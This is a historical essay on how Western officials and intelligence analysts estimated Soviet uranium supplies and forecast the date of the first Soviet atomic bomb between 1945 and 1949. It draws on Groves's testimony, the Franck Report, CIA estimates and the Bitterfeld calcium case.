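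McMahon asked whether the figures were a pure guess. Groves agreed that they were a guess, but said he based it on what the job had taken, which he knew better than anyone else. He added that he might be wrong in the other direction and that 40 to 50 years was possible. People who had been in some of these countries had told him that the system there would never produce men with the courage to make the necessary mistakes.

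Nearly all his evidence was about industry. Du Pont had used more than 10,000 subcontractors at Hanford, each supplying a different item. At least half of the items needed special know-how, some of which had taken American industry more than 18 months to learn. The best managers available had struggled for many months before the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge worked properly as a whole. He said they had learned about as much about running Hanford from building a pilot reactor as a reader learns about a three-column newspaper story from its headline. He thought a rival could master the basic science in about two years and would spend the rest of the time learning to build and run the plants.

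Senator Thomas Hart pointed out that Groves had not mentioned supplies of raw materials in this account, and asked whether Groves wanted to add anything. Groves replied that he would not discuss the subject in an open hearing, and that the press should not conclude from this that there was anything to discuss. The public transcript therefore does not show how much weight Groves privately gave to ore.

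A question that Senator Millard Tydings asked shortly before Hart's is a better clue. Tydings asked Groves to assume that a leading nation had the funds, that "the material was available under reasonably conceivable conditions", and that it had some luck in its discoveries, and then to say how long it would take. Groves gave the same answer, 15 to 20 years in secrecy and five to seven with help. If Tydings meant uranium, Groves expected a rival to need 15 to 20 years even with enough ore. Tydings may have meant supplies in general, and Groves may not have been listening closely to the conditions, but Groves did not say that his answer depended on the ore.

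A country can open mines and build plants at the same time. If the plants take 15 to 20 years and the poor ore takes ten, the ore adds no delay, but if the plants take only four years, the ore shortage determines when the country gets a bomb. On Groves's own figures, then, the scarcity premise was a fallback that would matter only if he was wrong about Soviet industry. He was still relying mainly on Soviet industrial weakness in 1948, when he defended his record in the Saturday Evening Post.

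Groves's assumption about help, by which he meant exact designs, specifications and metallurgical processes, was also doubtful. In the April memorandum he had told Stimson that the Soviet government had been trying since early 1943 to get detailed information on the project through espionage and other channels. He wrote that American counter-intelligence was watching these efforts carefully, and evidently thought that this was enough, but Soviet spies obtained much of what he meant by help. Even his short forecast was too long, since the Soviet test came three years and nine months after he testified.

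### Shorter forecasts

Other people close to the project expected a shorter monopoly. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and James Conant, a chemist who worked with him, estimated that a country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. Stimson's Interim Committee, set up to advise on the bomb, met leading industrialists on 1 June 1945. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the meeting strengthened the committee's belief that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production facilities. In the October minutes, a participant reported that all the scientists agreed the secret of construction would last only five to fifteen years, and that the only problem was industrial capacity.

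The table also includes two forecasts discussed below, by a group of Chicago scientists and by the consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

| Date | Who | Expected lead or delay | Main obstacle or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 3–4 years | Scientific and technical resources |
| June 1945 | Interim Committee | 3–10 years | Production plants |
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | 3–4 years, and 8–10 to draw level | Repeating American work |
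| October 1945 | Scientists, as reported in the minutes | 5–15 years | Industrial capacity |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15–20 years, or 5–7 with help | Industry, management and skilled labour |
| March 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal consultants | 5–20 years for a profound change | Knowledge and plants |

The forecasts can be compared only roughly because they do not all start from the same date or measure quite the same thing. The Soviet test came just over four years after Hiroshima, close to the shortest estimates. None of these forecasters gave an ore shortage as the main reason for delay.

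Groves told the senators that some scientists expected a shorter monopoly than he did because many of them, though they knew the science, had spent little time on the industrial problems. That criticism was fair to some of them. It does not explain the range of estimates from the June meeting, because the industrialists there ran companies that had helped build the plants. The longest of those estimates was 10 years, half of Groves's 20.

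### The Chicago scientists' case against relying on ore

The clearest contemporary attack on the scarcity premise came from inside the Manhattan Project. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had done the early work on plutonium reactors, sent the government a paper on the politics of the bomb. The German-born physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Szilard. They are best remembered for arguing that the United States should demonstrate the bomb to other nations before considering its use against Japan, but in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) they also asked whether the country could make itself safe by monopolising uranium.

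The Franck Report conceded that Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but gave three reasons not to rely on this. The old deposits in Czechoslovakia were outside the Western sphere. Russia was known to be mining radium on its own territory. And Russia covered a fifth of the earth's land, with more territory in its sphere of influence, so the chance that it contained no large reserves was "too small to serve as a basis for security". Two weeks earlier, Szilard, who signed the report, had heard Byrnes claim that Russia had no uranium, and the passage reads like a reply.

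The Czechoslovak point was correct, and Groves had left it out of his memorandum to Stimson seven weeks earlier. The radium point was strong evidence that the Soviet Union had some uranium, but weaker evidence that it had enough. If the Soviet radium came from uranium ore, producing 50 grams would have required ore containing about 150 tonnes of uranium, enough for the first two reactors. But the Franck Report gave no figure for Soviet radium production, and without one nobody could tell whether the mines were large or tiny.

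The argument from land area can be tested by assuming that uranium deposits are scattered at random over the world's land. If there are only four, the chance that none lies in a given fifth of the land is about 41 per cent. With ten deposits it falls to 11 per cent, and with twenty to about one per cent. Real deposits depend on the local geology, so these figures are only approximate. Only four major sources were known, so the Soviet Union could quite possibly have had none of the very rich ore. But poorer deposits were bound to be more numerous, and a country of that size was very unlikely to have none of them.

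The Chicago group and Groves disagreed less about the facts than it appears. By December Groves also thought that the Soviet Union had a large tonnage of poor ore. They disagreed about how to act on an uncertain fact. Groves thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to get at its ore soon, while Franck and his colleagues asked whether the United States could stake its safety on that judgment. When a mistake could destroy whole cities, it takes much less evidence to reject the scarcity premise than to rely on it.

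They also expected ore to matter less over time. They wrote that the United States would soon learn to turn the common isotopes of uranium and thorium into explosive material, which could provide a really substantial stockpile in five or six years. If a country could get more explosive from each tonne of uranium, having few tonnes would be less of a handicap. They were right that ore would matter less, but a country would still need enough uranium to start a reactor before it could benefit.

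The Chicago group's argument was weakest on industry. They estimated that another country would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, mainly because Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. They did not work out how long it would take to build another Hanford, the part of the problem Groves knew best. Their forecast turned out to be much better than his, but they had not shown why Soviet factories could do the work in that time.

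### The same geology used for international control

On 15 November 1945, two weeks before Groves testified, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared publicly that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out what international control would require. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, with David Lilienthal as chair.

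Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, on 16 March 1946. The report described two arguments for a lasting monopoly, that other countries lacked the knowledge and that they lacked the industry, and noted that both had met widespread scepticism. It used a shortage of ore as a reason to think that international control could work, but did not list it as an argument for a lasting monopoly.

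*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. The Authority would do all the mining and refining and keep surveying for new deposits. The main advantage was that violations would be easier to detect. Any uranium mine the Authority didn't run would be illegal, so its existence alone would be a warning, and inspectors would not have to work out whether a nation's mine was really for peaceful purposes. The Authority had to control raw materials before it took over the American plants or bombs.

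In an edited version of *The "Franck Report"* (1945), the Chicago scientists had already proposed a simpler plan, with international agents at the mines and each nation allotted too little uranium for large-scale separation. They saw that this would also prevent anyone from developing nuclear power. The consultants avoided the problem by having the Authority produce dangerous material itself and lease it out in a form that would be hard to use in bombs.

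The consultants' plan did not depend on which countries had the ore. A large Soviet deposit would ruin a policy based on scarcity, but under the plan the Authority would mine it like any other.

Poor ore could still cause trouble for the plan. If a determined government could use rock with a tenth of a per cent of oxide, it could hide a mine in many more places than the consultants' reference to "very special" geological conditions suggests. They partly allowed for this by proposing that the Authority study how to recover uranium from low-grade materials and have a permanent right to re-survey any region as knowledge improved. The Authority might also decide not to work deposits whose output was hard to audit. Finally, the consultants argued that, whatever the geology, a secret programme would need so many large and unusual operations between the mine and the bomb that no country could hide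 the whole effort.

Acheson's committee sent the plan to Byrnes with a covering letter dated 17 March. Bush, Conant and Groves all signed it, although their forecasts were very different. They wrote that a nation with the industry, the scientists and "the necessary raw materials to develop atomic armament within five years" might save as much as a year by learning what the plan required the United States to disclose. They also expressed serious doubt that any nation apart from Britain and Canada could manage such a programme. Bush and Conant could read the five years as a real possibility, and Groves could read the doubt as his own view. Ore was one of the conditions for developing weapons within five years, but the signatories did not say whether the Soviet Union met it.

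The plan never came into force. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet government would not accept it. No international survey team entered the Soviet Union to look for uranium, so American analysts had to keep estimating its ore from outside.

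## How analysts turned estimates of ore into a date for the Soviet bomb

Between the autumn of 1946 and the spring of 1947, the work of forecasting the Soviet bomb moved from Groves's staff to a new civilian agency, the Central Intelligence Group, which became the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in September 1947. Its Office of Reports and Estimates had to combine what every American intelligence service knew into a single judgment. The atomic specialists were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan District, who had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. But Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field reported that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union.

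Uranium looked easier to measure because geologists had surveyed Soviet territory before the war. An analyst who trusted their surveys could estimate the tonnage of ore, how much plutonium it would yield and how many bombs that would make. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, calls ore an obvious starting point for the analysts. But the tonnage did not show when the Soviets would have a bomb, so the analysts had to base the date on something else.

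### The forecasts, 1946 to 1949

The first estimate came on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a paper on several kinds of Soviet weapon. The Office thought the Soviet Union would probably bring a bomb to the production stage between 1950 and 1953, and could have a stockpile by 1956. Its analysts admitted that any such projection was "at best educated guesswork". They listed their grounds as Soviet science and industry, the record of Soviet and captured German scientists, and American experience, and did not include ore among them.

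On 15 December 1947 the CIA's director, Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent a forecast with a later date for the Soviet bomb to Senator Hickenlooper, who now chaired Congress's atomic energy committee. According to the forecast, it was doubtful that the Russians could produce a bomb before 1953 and almost certain that they could not do so before 1951.

Seven months later, in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), Hillenkoetter told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most probable. He also said that no information since December required a change in the argument, although the earliest date had moved up from 1951 to mid-1950. The CIA repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

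| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Use made of ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 1950–53 | Not among the stated grounds |
| 1 June 1947 | Central Intelligence Group's atomic analysts | January 1950 at the very earliest | A reason to doubt that the Russians could run two large reactors |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | Helped set the number of bombs |
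| 6 July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable | Higher reserves, so more bombs; dates unaffected |
| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 | Main ground for the date |
| 1 July 1949 | Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee (American) | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable | Set the size of the 1957 stockpile |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Same as 1 July | Soviet use of poor ore "impossible to estimate" in scale |

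Ore was the main reason for the date only in the British estimate. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which coordinated intelligence for the British chiefs of staff, agreed with the Americans that the lack of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviet Union had gained from German scientists and spying. Yet the committee's date was two and a half years earlier than the CIA's most probable date. Both groups believed the ore shortage was severe, but their dates also depended on guesses about factories, reactors and Soviet engineers, and those guesses differed.

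The standard for good ore was part of the problem. According to Steury, high-grade ore meant at least 50 per cent uranium, and the Soviet Union had to use ore that often held as little as 1 or 2 per cent. But the Congo's ore, the main American supply, averaged only 13 per cent oxide, so the lack of 50 per cent ore was a poor reason to expect a long delay.

### The figures of June 1947

The clearest surviving example of the analysts' reasoning is a status report of 1 June 1947. Henry Lowenhaupt, a scientist who worked on these estimates, quoted it at length many years later in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, an article for the CIA's internal journal. By his account, the analysts had evidence that the Soviet Union was building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. They found it "particularly significant" that the uranium they credited to the Soviet Union, 514 tons of uranium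 oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, could not support a project of that size.

It takes only a little arithmetic to see how much uranium this was:

- The 514 tons of oxide held about 436 tons of uranium. On the American analysts' own figures, the Soviet Union already had nearly three times what its first two reactors needed before it mined anything more.
- Adding the reserves gives about 2,636 tons, enough for roughly 110 bombs of the Nagasaki type at 24 tonnes each.

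The second result holds only if Soviet reactors got as much plutonium from each tonne as Hanford did, each bomb used as much plutonium as the Nagasaki bomb, miners recovered all the reserves, and the mills and refineries lost nothing. It also requires the 2,200 tons to be metric tons of uranium rather than oxide. If the analysts used short tons, the total falls to about 100 bombs. If they counted oxide instead of uranium, it falls to about 96, and if a quarter of the uranium was lost, it falls to about 82. No reasonable correction would lower the total enough to cast doubt on a first bomb.

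Lowenhaupt also gave figures that can be used to check the claim about the two reactors. He recalled that in 1949 analysts estimated that a pair of reactors like those at Hanford would need 200 tons of uranium for the initial load and about 500 tons a year after that. The 1947 total would therefore have been enough to start both reactors and run them for almost five years, long enough to make about 100 bombs. The reactors would indeed have run out of uranium within a few years, which was a good reason to doubt that the Soviets could sustain a large permanent arsenal, but not that they could build the reactors and test a bomb. American planners, who expected Hanford to run for a long time, may have had a permanent arsenal in mind.

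The analysts based the date in the same report on the pace of the American project, not on the tonnage of ore. They supposed that by June 1947 the Soviet Union had at best a very small pilot reactor, comparable to the one the Americans had first operated in Chicago in December 1942. They then assumed, as the worst case, that Soviet engineers would proceed at the American pace. The Americans had taken thirty-one and a half months to get from the Chicago reactor to the first test in New Mexico in July 1945. Adding the same interval to 1 June 1947 gives the middle of January 1950, and the analysts called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit".

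But they had the wrong starting point. F-1, the experimental Soviet reactor, sustained its first chain reaction on 25 December 1946, more than five months before the report. Adding the same American interval to that date gives about 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. The closeness is partly luck, since Soviet engineers did not repeat every American step at the same speed. Still, a better estimate of when F-1 started would have improved the forecast more than a better estimate of ore. Lowenhaupt called the belief that the pilot reactor started in mid- to late 1947 crucial to the forecast's earliest date. Adding the American interval to that start gives roughly the first half of 1950.

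The CIA's memorandum of July 1948 is further evidence that estimates of ore had little effect on the predicted date of the first Soviet bomb. Hillenkoetter told Truman that, after further talks with geologists, more reading and some information from the field, his analysts now thought they had underestimated the uranium available to the Soviet Union. "As a result," he wrote, "the estimated production of bombs has been increased," but he did not bring forward the estimated dates for the first bomb. By 1955 the Soviet Union might have at most 20 bombs if it completed the first in 1953, or at most 50 if it completed the first in 1950.

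Fifty bombs would take about 1,200 tonnes of uranium if each used as much as the Manhattan Project's did, which is less than half the total reserves estimated in 1947. So the analysts were probably assuming that the mines would produce ore slowly or that the reactors would use it slowly. Reserves limit how many bombs a country can eventually make, but they would have set the date of the first Soviet bomb only if they had been too small to fill the first reactors. For that to be true, the 1947 estimate would have had to be about seventeen times too high.

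### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts also had evidence from a chemical works in eastern Germany of how much uranium the Soviet Union was preparing to use. In December 1946 an engineer from the former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld told the Americans in Berlin that the works had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and that trucks took it away every afternoon. By mid-January the Americans had confirmed the report and learned that the Soviet authorities wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to make it purer.

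No ordinary customer used calcium in that way. During the war the plant had made about 5 tons a month for manufacturers of radio tubes, and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. Neither use required calcium so pure that it had to be distilled. American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic purposes. Steury gives this as total American production, but Lowenhaupt's account shows that the Atomic Energy Commission was also buying calcium, so the total was higher.

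A uranium plant needs calcium, or something like it, to turn uranium compounds into metal. Calcium binds to fluorine more strongly than uranium does, so heating it with uranium tetrafluoride frees the uranium:

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

In theory, 80 tons of calcium can free 238 tons of uranium, so 30 tons of calcium a month could yield 89 tons of metal. Plants use more calcium than the equation requires. At two tons of uranium for each ton of calcium, the monthly yield is about 60 tons, which was the intelligence figure.

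Engineers can also start from uranium oxide, as the German company Auergesellschaft had done during the war, with the same proportions:

UO₂ + 2Ca → U + 2CaO

Frank Spedding, who ran the uranium research laboratory at Ames, Iowa, told the analysts that uranium oxide always gave a poor product, whereas the fluoride melted properly and gave excellent metal. Calcium fluoride melts at about 1,400 degrees Celsius, so the heavy uranium can sink through it and collect, while lime (calcium oxide) stays solid to well over 2,000 degrees. American plants normally used magnesium instead of calcium because it was cheaper. Whichever uranium compound they chose, Soviet engineers needed calcium almost free of boron and other elements that absorb neutrons, which explained why they distilled it.

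At 60 tons a month, Soviet factories could have made the metal for the first two reactors in ten weeks. Steury finds it incredible, in retrospect, that the Office paid so little attention. The analysts believed the calcium was for uranium but rejected the scale it implied, because it was more uranium than they thought the Soviet Union had.

Analysts had some reason to be cautious about the figure of 60 tons of uranium a month, since it was based on an order for 30 tons of calcium a month, not on actual output. Distillation limited production at Bitterfeld, partly because the works was short of vacuum pumps. British analysts counted only about 112 tons of distilled calcium by the end of 1947, about half of it reasonably pure. That half could have made something like 110 tons of uranium, well short of 60 tons a month but not far from what the first two reactors needed. Even if the works was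 missing its target, the target still showed how much uranium Soviet planners expected to have, and they knew more about their own ore than anyone in Washington did.

A source with access to the firm's records supplied a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a steel town east of Moscow. The analysts already had reason to think that Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked on uranium at Auergesellschaft, was making uranium metal there for the Soviet government. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom Soviet officials had taken to Elektrostal for a job interview, had turned down the job, returned to Germany and told the Americans about it. A second source, run by the British, supplied monthly shipping figures box by box. Lowenhaupt thought that by 1948 the British knew as much about the technical side of the calcium plant as the Russians did.

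British and American officers thought the calcium important enough to sabotage. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who led British atomic intelligence and had once been a chemist at Bitterfeld, suggested adding boron to it, but he worried that routine tests would expose his agent. An American colleague, Charles Campbell, remembered that the Manhattan District had made boron containing nearly 90 per cent boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, against 20 per cent in natural boron. Each gram would do about four and a half times the damage, so the agent could add less. The Atomic Energy Commission lent the material. Then distillation at Bitterfeld stopped for about a year, and the agent refused to add the larger dose needed for undistilled calcium. The plan ended with the Soviet test.

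In mid-1949, the analysts' calcium and ore estimates still disagreed. They calculated that Bitterfeld's 680 tons of distilled calcium could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but their ore estimate was 850 tons probable and 1,320 possible. The calcium was consistent with a long-term plan for two Hanford-type reactors, but they reduced this to fit the ore estimate, and their forecast that summer allowed for only one Hanford-type reactor or one heavy-water reactor. Even 850 tons was more than five times what the first two reactors needed, so the discrepancy affected estimates of how many bombs the Soviet Union could build in the 1950s.

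The analysts also misread a clue to the date in the calcium specifications. In November 1946 the Soviet customers sent Bitterfeld purity limits based only on the theoretical rate at which each impurity absorbs neutrons. In February 1947 they sent much more realistic limits. Lowenhaupt later realised that the F-1 reactor had started between those dates, so Soviet physicists could by then measure what a reactor would tolerate. At the time, his section thought the physicists had been experimenting with a partial model about a tenth of the size of a reactor. He wrote that the section's guesses "were running six months too late."

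### Whether the ore figures counted Saxony and Bohemia

The Soviet Union could also get ore from outside its borders, in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. If the analysts' reserve figures left out these territories, that alone might explain why the figures were too low. The 1947 report gave the tonnage of ore "available to the Russians", which could include ore from both territories, but the passage Lowenhaupt quoted does not break it down by place.

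Western intelligence knew about Bohemian ore. The British learned in 1946 that a ten-ton freight car of uranium ore was leaving the Jáchymov area for Elektrostal every ten days, according to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, which comes to about 365 tons of ore a year. Nobody reported the grade, but the ore would hold about 36 tons of oxide at 10 per cent and only about 7 at 2 per cent. An analyst who relied on the freight cars alone would have concluded that Jáchymov was producing little more than before the war. Krebs also reported that a former director of the mines, a Dr Patzschke, was prospecting for uranium near Tashkent in Central Asia. The Americans learned from this that the Soviet Union was looking for ore at home, but not whether it had found any.

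By the summer of 1949 the analysts were counting both territories. R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic energy matters at the State Department, explained the estimate of 1 July in a covering note, which gives the expected yearly output of oxide by source:

| Source | Estimated oxide per year, mid-1949 |
|---|---|
| Saxony | 250–400 tons |
| Czechoslovakia | 200–250 tons |
| Poland and Bulgaria | Small quantities |
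| All sources outside the Soviet Union | 470–700 tons |
| Soviet Union (by subtraction) | 100–150 tons |
| Total | 570–850 tons |

The Americans now estimated that about four-fifths of the Soviet programme's uranium came from outside Soviet borders. Their figure for Czechoslovakia alone was at least five times the roughly 36 tons of uranium that the freight cars of 1946 could have carried, even assuming a generous ore grade.

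The analysts knew about the mines but expected them to run out. Arneson wrote that the Soviet Union was "hurriedly cleaning out" the Saxon deposits and should exhaust them in about a year, and that the Czechoslovak mines would last until 1955–57. He estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957, slightly less than the 1947 report's total of 2,636. The totals may be close because the 1947 report already counted ore from Saxony and Bohemia, or because it included more ore from the Soviet Union itself than the later estimate did. They are not quite comparable, because the later one covers only mines operating at the time.

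The weak point was the restriction to working mines. Estimating the ore left in them is a reasonable way to forecast the next year's output, but using that method to forecast eight years ahead meant assuming that Soviet geologists, who could go wherever they liked in Saxony, would find nothing new. Wismut, the Soviet company that mined there, was still producing uranium four decades later.

Mistakes about Saxony could hardly have changed the forecast date of the first bomb, because Arneson's note gives a probable stock of 1,325 tons of oxide by July 1949. This contained about 1,120 tons of uranium, more than seven times what the first two reactors needed. Lowenhaupt's figure of 850 tons for the same summer is about a quarter lower, perhaps because he allowed for refining losses. In the July estimate, other parts of the programme limited the date. The Americans had proof of a large Soviet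 effort to make heavy water, and if the Soviet Union meant to use only heavy-water reactors, it could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951. Arneson called the stock of heavy water "the absolutely limiting factor" in that case. Analysts gave an alternative date of mid-1950 to account for signs that Soviet engineers had finished a plant for extracting plutonium.

Arneson also reported that there were not even low-grade rumours of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor. In fact both early Soviet reactors used graphite. The analysts could have inferred this from the calcium, because the Soviet customers demanded a purity high enough for a graphite reactor, and a heavy-water reactor tolerates many more impurities. Looking back, Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody drew this conclusion. He supposed his colleagues were thinking of American practice, since the United States used its very pure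 uranium in both kinds of reactor.

Ore did determine the estimated size of the stockpile. Arneson's figure for 1957 assumed 2,500 tons of metal and twice as much plutonium per ton as the Americans had been getting. The Soviet Union could achieve that yield by leaving the fuel in the reactor longer, and he reasoned that its shortage of uranium would make it more willing to take the extra risk. If it did not, it might have only half as many bombs, about 100 at the Manhattan Project's rate instead of about 200.

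### Export controls and the slip to 1953

If ore did not lead the CIA to prefer 1953, trust in Western export controls may have. Steury thinks the forecast probably slipped to 1953 or beyond because the analysts believed these controls kept the Soviet Union commercially isolated. In a report of 17 March 1948, they judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because laboratory and experimental equipment was scarce.

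He mistakenly writes that from April 1946 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) restricted all equipment that might be useful in producing uranium. The United States and its allies used COCOM to agree what not to sell to the Soviet bloc, but they did not set it up until late 1949. It began work in January 1950, after the Soviet test. The date probably comes from Lowenhaupt, who wrote that "we in the U.S." had put vacuum pumps on the "COCOM" list in April 1946. Lowenhaupt put the name in quotation marks, apparently using it as a familiar label for an earlier American list.

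The difference affects how much the controls could have achieved. The American list could stop American sales, and it blocked an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, for vacuum pumps. In mid-1947 the American military command in Europe also stopped shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone, after Bitterfeld engineers described shortages of both. But before COCOM, no joint committee restricted sales by manufacturers in other countries.

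The American controls also failed to stop some Soviet purchases. Between December 1946 and June 1948 a Soviet officer named Sidenko, who had earlier worked in the atomic programme's Berlin office, served at Amtorg. American investigators identified about three million dollars' worth of goods that his group had bought, apparently for the bomb project. The goods included the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium ore waste. Because uranium ore contains so little radium, a country with hardly any ore would have had little reason to buy such a plant.

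Lowenhaupt doubted that anyone could tell whether the controls had slowed the Soviet programme, or by how much. He was sure only that they had forced Soviet and East European industries to make a wider range of things for themselves.

### Explaining the mistake after the test

An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test on 3 September 1949. According to Burr (2009), a historian who assembled the declassified documents, the analysts who wrote the forecasts were so far removed from the scientists studying the debris that on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the explosion, they issued a paper still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A later paper, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, attributed the success to the top priority the Soviet government had given the programme.

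Hillenkoetter defended the agency before the congressional committee on 17 October, saying that his people had been wrong by only "a few months" and that he did not think they had been taken by surprise. This was true of the forecast's earliest date, mid-1950, which was about ten months late. McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, then read out the most probable date, mid-1953, which was nearly four years late.

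Willard Machle, the assistant director for scientific intelligence, gave the harshest verdict inside the CIA. On 29 September he complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" and traced it to estimates of the Soviet Union's domestic uranium, which rested "entirely on geologic reasoning" from pre-war data. He had a strong case on the calcium, where analysts had trusted old surveys over fresh evidence from a working factory. His complaint explains the predicted date of the bomb less well. By July 1949 most of the uranium in the estimate came from Saxony and Czechoslovakia, and a year earlier the CIA had raised its estimate of Soviet reserves without predicting an earlier first bomb.

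Lowenhaupt, who had taken part in the work, blamed "hubris". He wrote that his colleagues had never considered that the Russians might be planning with full engineering information and that the American ore figures might be too low. This describes the June 1947 report well, but it is a participant's judgment, made long afterwards. He thought the overall estimates of the scale of Soviet production were not too bad, though.

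Steury draws on Charles Ziegler's 1997 study of the estimates, which gives more attention to ore. According to Ziegler, by 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining deposits in the Urals that were usable, though much poorer than the best Western ones. Western analysts had no direct evidence of these deposits. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, suggested in his memoirs that Soviet deception caused the West's confidence. Steury rejects this, arguing that the pre-war surveys were enough to produce that confidence.

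Steury's explanation is broader. Scientists used to hard data may have distrusted reports from secret sources. The Office was also busy with Berlin, Italy and Soviet intentions in general, and none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. It did not believe that spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet Union. Steury mainly blames a failure to piece the evidence together. He also argues that American experience gave the analysts an invalid timetable. This argument is harder to accept because counting the American interval from F-1 gives a date within three weeks of the Soviet test.

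Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, blames the way atomic intelligence was organised. During the war Groves had run a single atomic intelligence service, which correctly concluded that Germany would not have a bomb in time. Houghton argues that the government broke this service up after the war, and that the effort against the Soviet Union then failed at collecting information, analysing it and getting it to policymakers. He describes a vicious circle in which poor estimates made the danger look distant, which removed any urgency about improving them. Steury's count of 80 papers, none of them on the bomb, supports that. The Bitterfeld case suggests that collection did not fail completely, since the agents there delivered almost everything anyone could have asked of them, though the Americans had almost no sources inside the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt also recalled that Groves's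 foreign intelligence section had moved to the new agency as a unit, so the break with wartime practice was less complete than Houghton suggests.

The forecast's two dates were probably wrong for different reasons. The earliest date was too late mainly because the analysts did not know that F-1 was running. The most probable date was three years later, and neither Hillenkoetter's memorandum to Truman nor Arneson's note shows how anyone arrived at that gap. The belief that ore was scarce made the delay seem plausible, and it gave the analysts a reason to set aside the one body of evidence that pointed to a large and urgent programme.

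## The ore and captured oxide available inside the Soviet Union

In January 1947 Soviet officials estimated their country's uranium reserves at about 1,400 tonnes. Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, takes the figure from Russian document collections and thinks it probably refers to uranium metal. The American estimate made five months later was higher, at 2,200 tons, but it may have included ore in Saxony and Bohemia. Soviet officials thought their country was short of uranium, which was true in the first years.

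### The mines before the war

Russian uranium mining began at Tiuia-Muiun, on the edge of the Fergana Valley in what is now Kyrgyzstan. In 1899 the copper prospector V. A. Spechev took a sample there, but lost interest when it held little copper. Scientists in St Petersburg later found uranium in the sample, and in 1908 a company began mining the site for radium, according to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021).

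The Soviet state reopened the Tiuia-Muiun mine in 1923 and worked it until 1936, when miners hit groundwater. They dug about 5,000 tonnes of ore containing between 0.14 and 4.52 per cent uranium oxide, which Mellor equates with 17 to 20 grams of radium. At three tonnes of uranium per gram of radium, the ore held some 50 to 60 tonnes of uranium, a little over 1 per cent on average. That is slightly more than the 46 tonnes the F-1 reactor needed.

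In June 1945 the Chicago scientists argued from Soviet radium mining that the country must have uranium. They were right, but radium production was a poor guide to how much uranium it had. The Tiuia-Muiun mine had produced ore containing only about four tonnes of uranium a year, and after it closed the main Soviet source of radium was salt water from the Ukhta oil field in northern Russia rather than uranium ore.

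The other important deposit was Taboshar in northern Tajikistan. In 1925 government geologists found a highly radioactive rock in a museum collection, and two years later they traced it to Taboshar. Mellor calls the deposit the richest source of uranium known in the Soviet Union for decades, though its ore was low-grade. The mine shut in 1929 and reopened on a small scale in the mid-1930s. In 1941 officials downgraded its status, which the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky called "unintentional sabotage".

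Vernadsky had been trying for years to interest the state in radioactive minerals. In 1940, after the discovery of fission, he and two former pupils, Alexander Fersman and Vitaly Khlopin, appealed to the Academy of Sciences, which set up a Commission on the Uranium Problem under Khlopin. To get money for mining, the commission had to show a practical use for uranium, but it needed more uranium for the experiments that might find one. At the end of 1940 it had 1.5 tonnes.

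Mellor writes that the commission planned to prospect only in Central Asia, where geologists already knew of deposits. Ichikawa, following an earlier American history, writes that the 1940 search also found ore at Krivoy Rog in Ukraine and near Stavropol in the North Caucasus, though he dates the discovery of the main mines there to 1946–47. Geologists may have noticed signs of uranium in 1940 and found the workable ore only after the war. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped the commission's work.

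### The wartime search

Stalin took up the bomb project seriously in the autumn of 1942. On 27 November the State Defense Committee, the small group through which he ran the war, ordered officials to organise uranium mining. They reopened the Taboshar mine and looked for new deposits in 1943 and 1944. Mellor describes a large-scale search that found nothing new, but Shamberg (2001) writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that very little prospecting took place in those two years.

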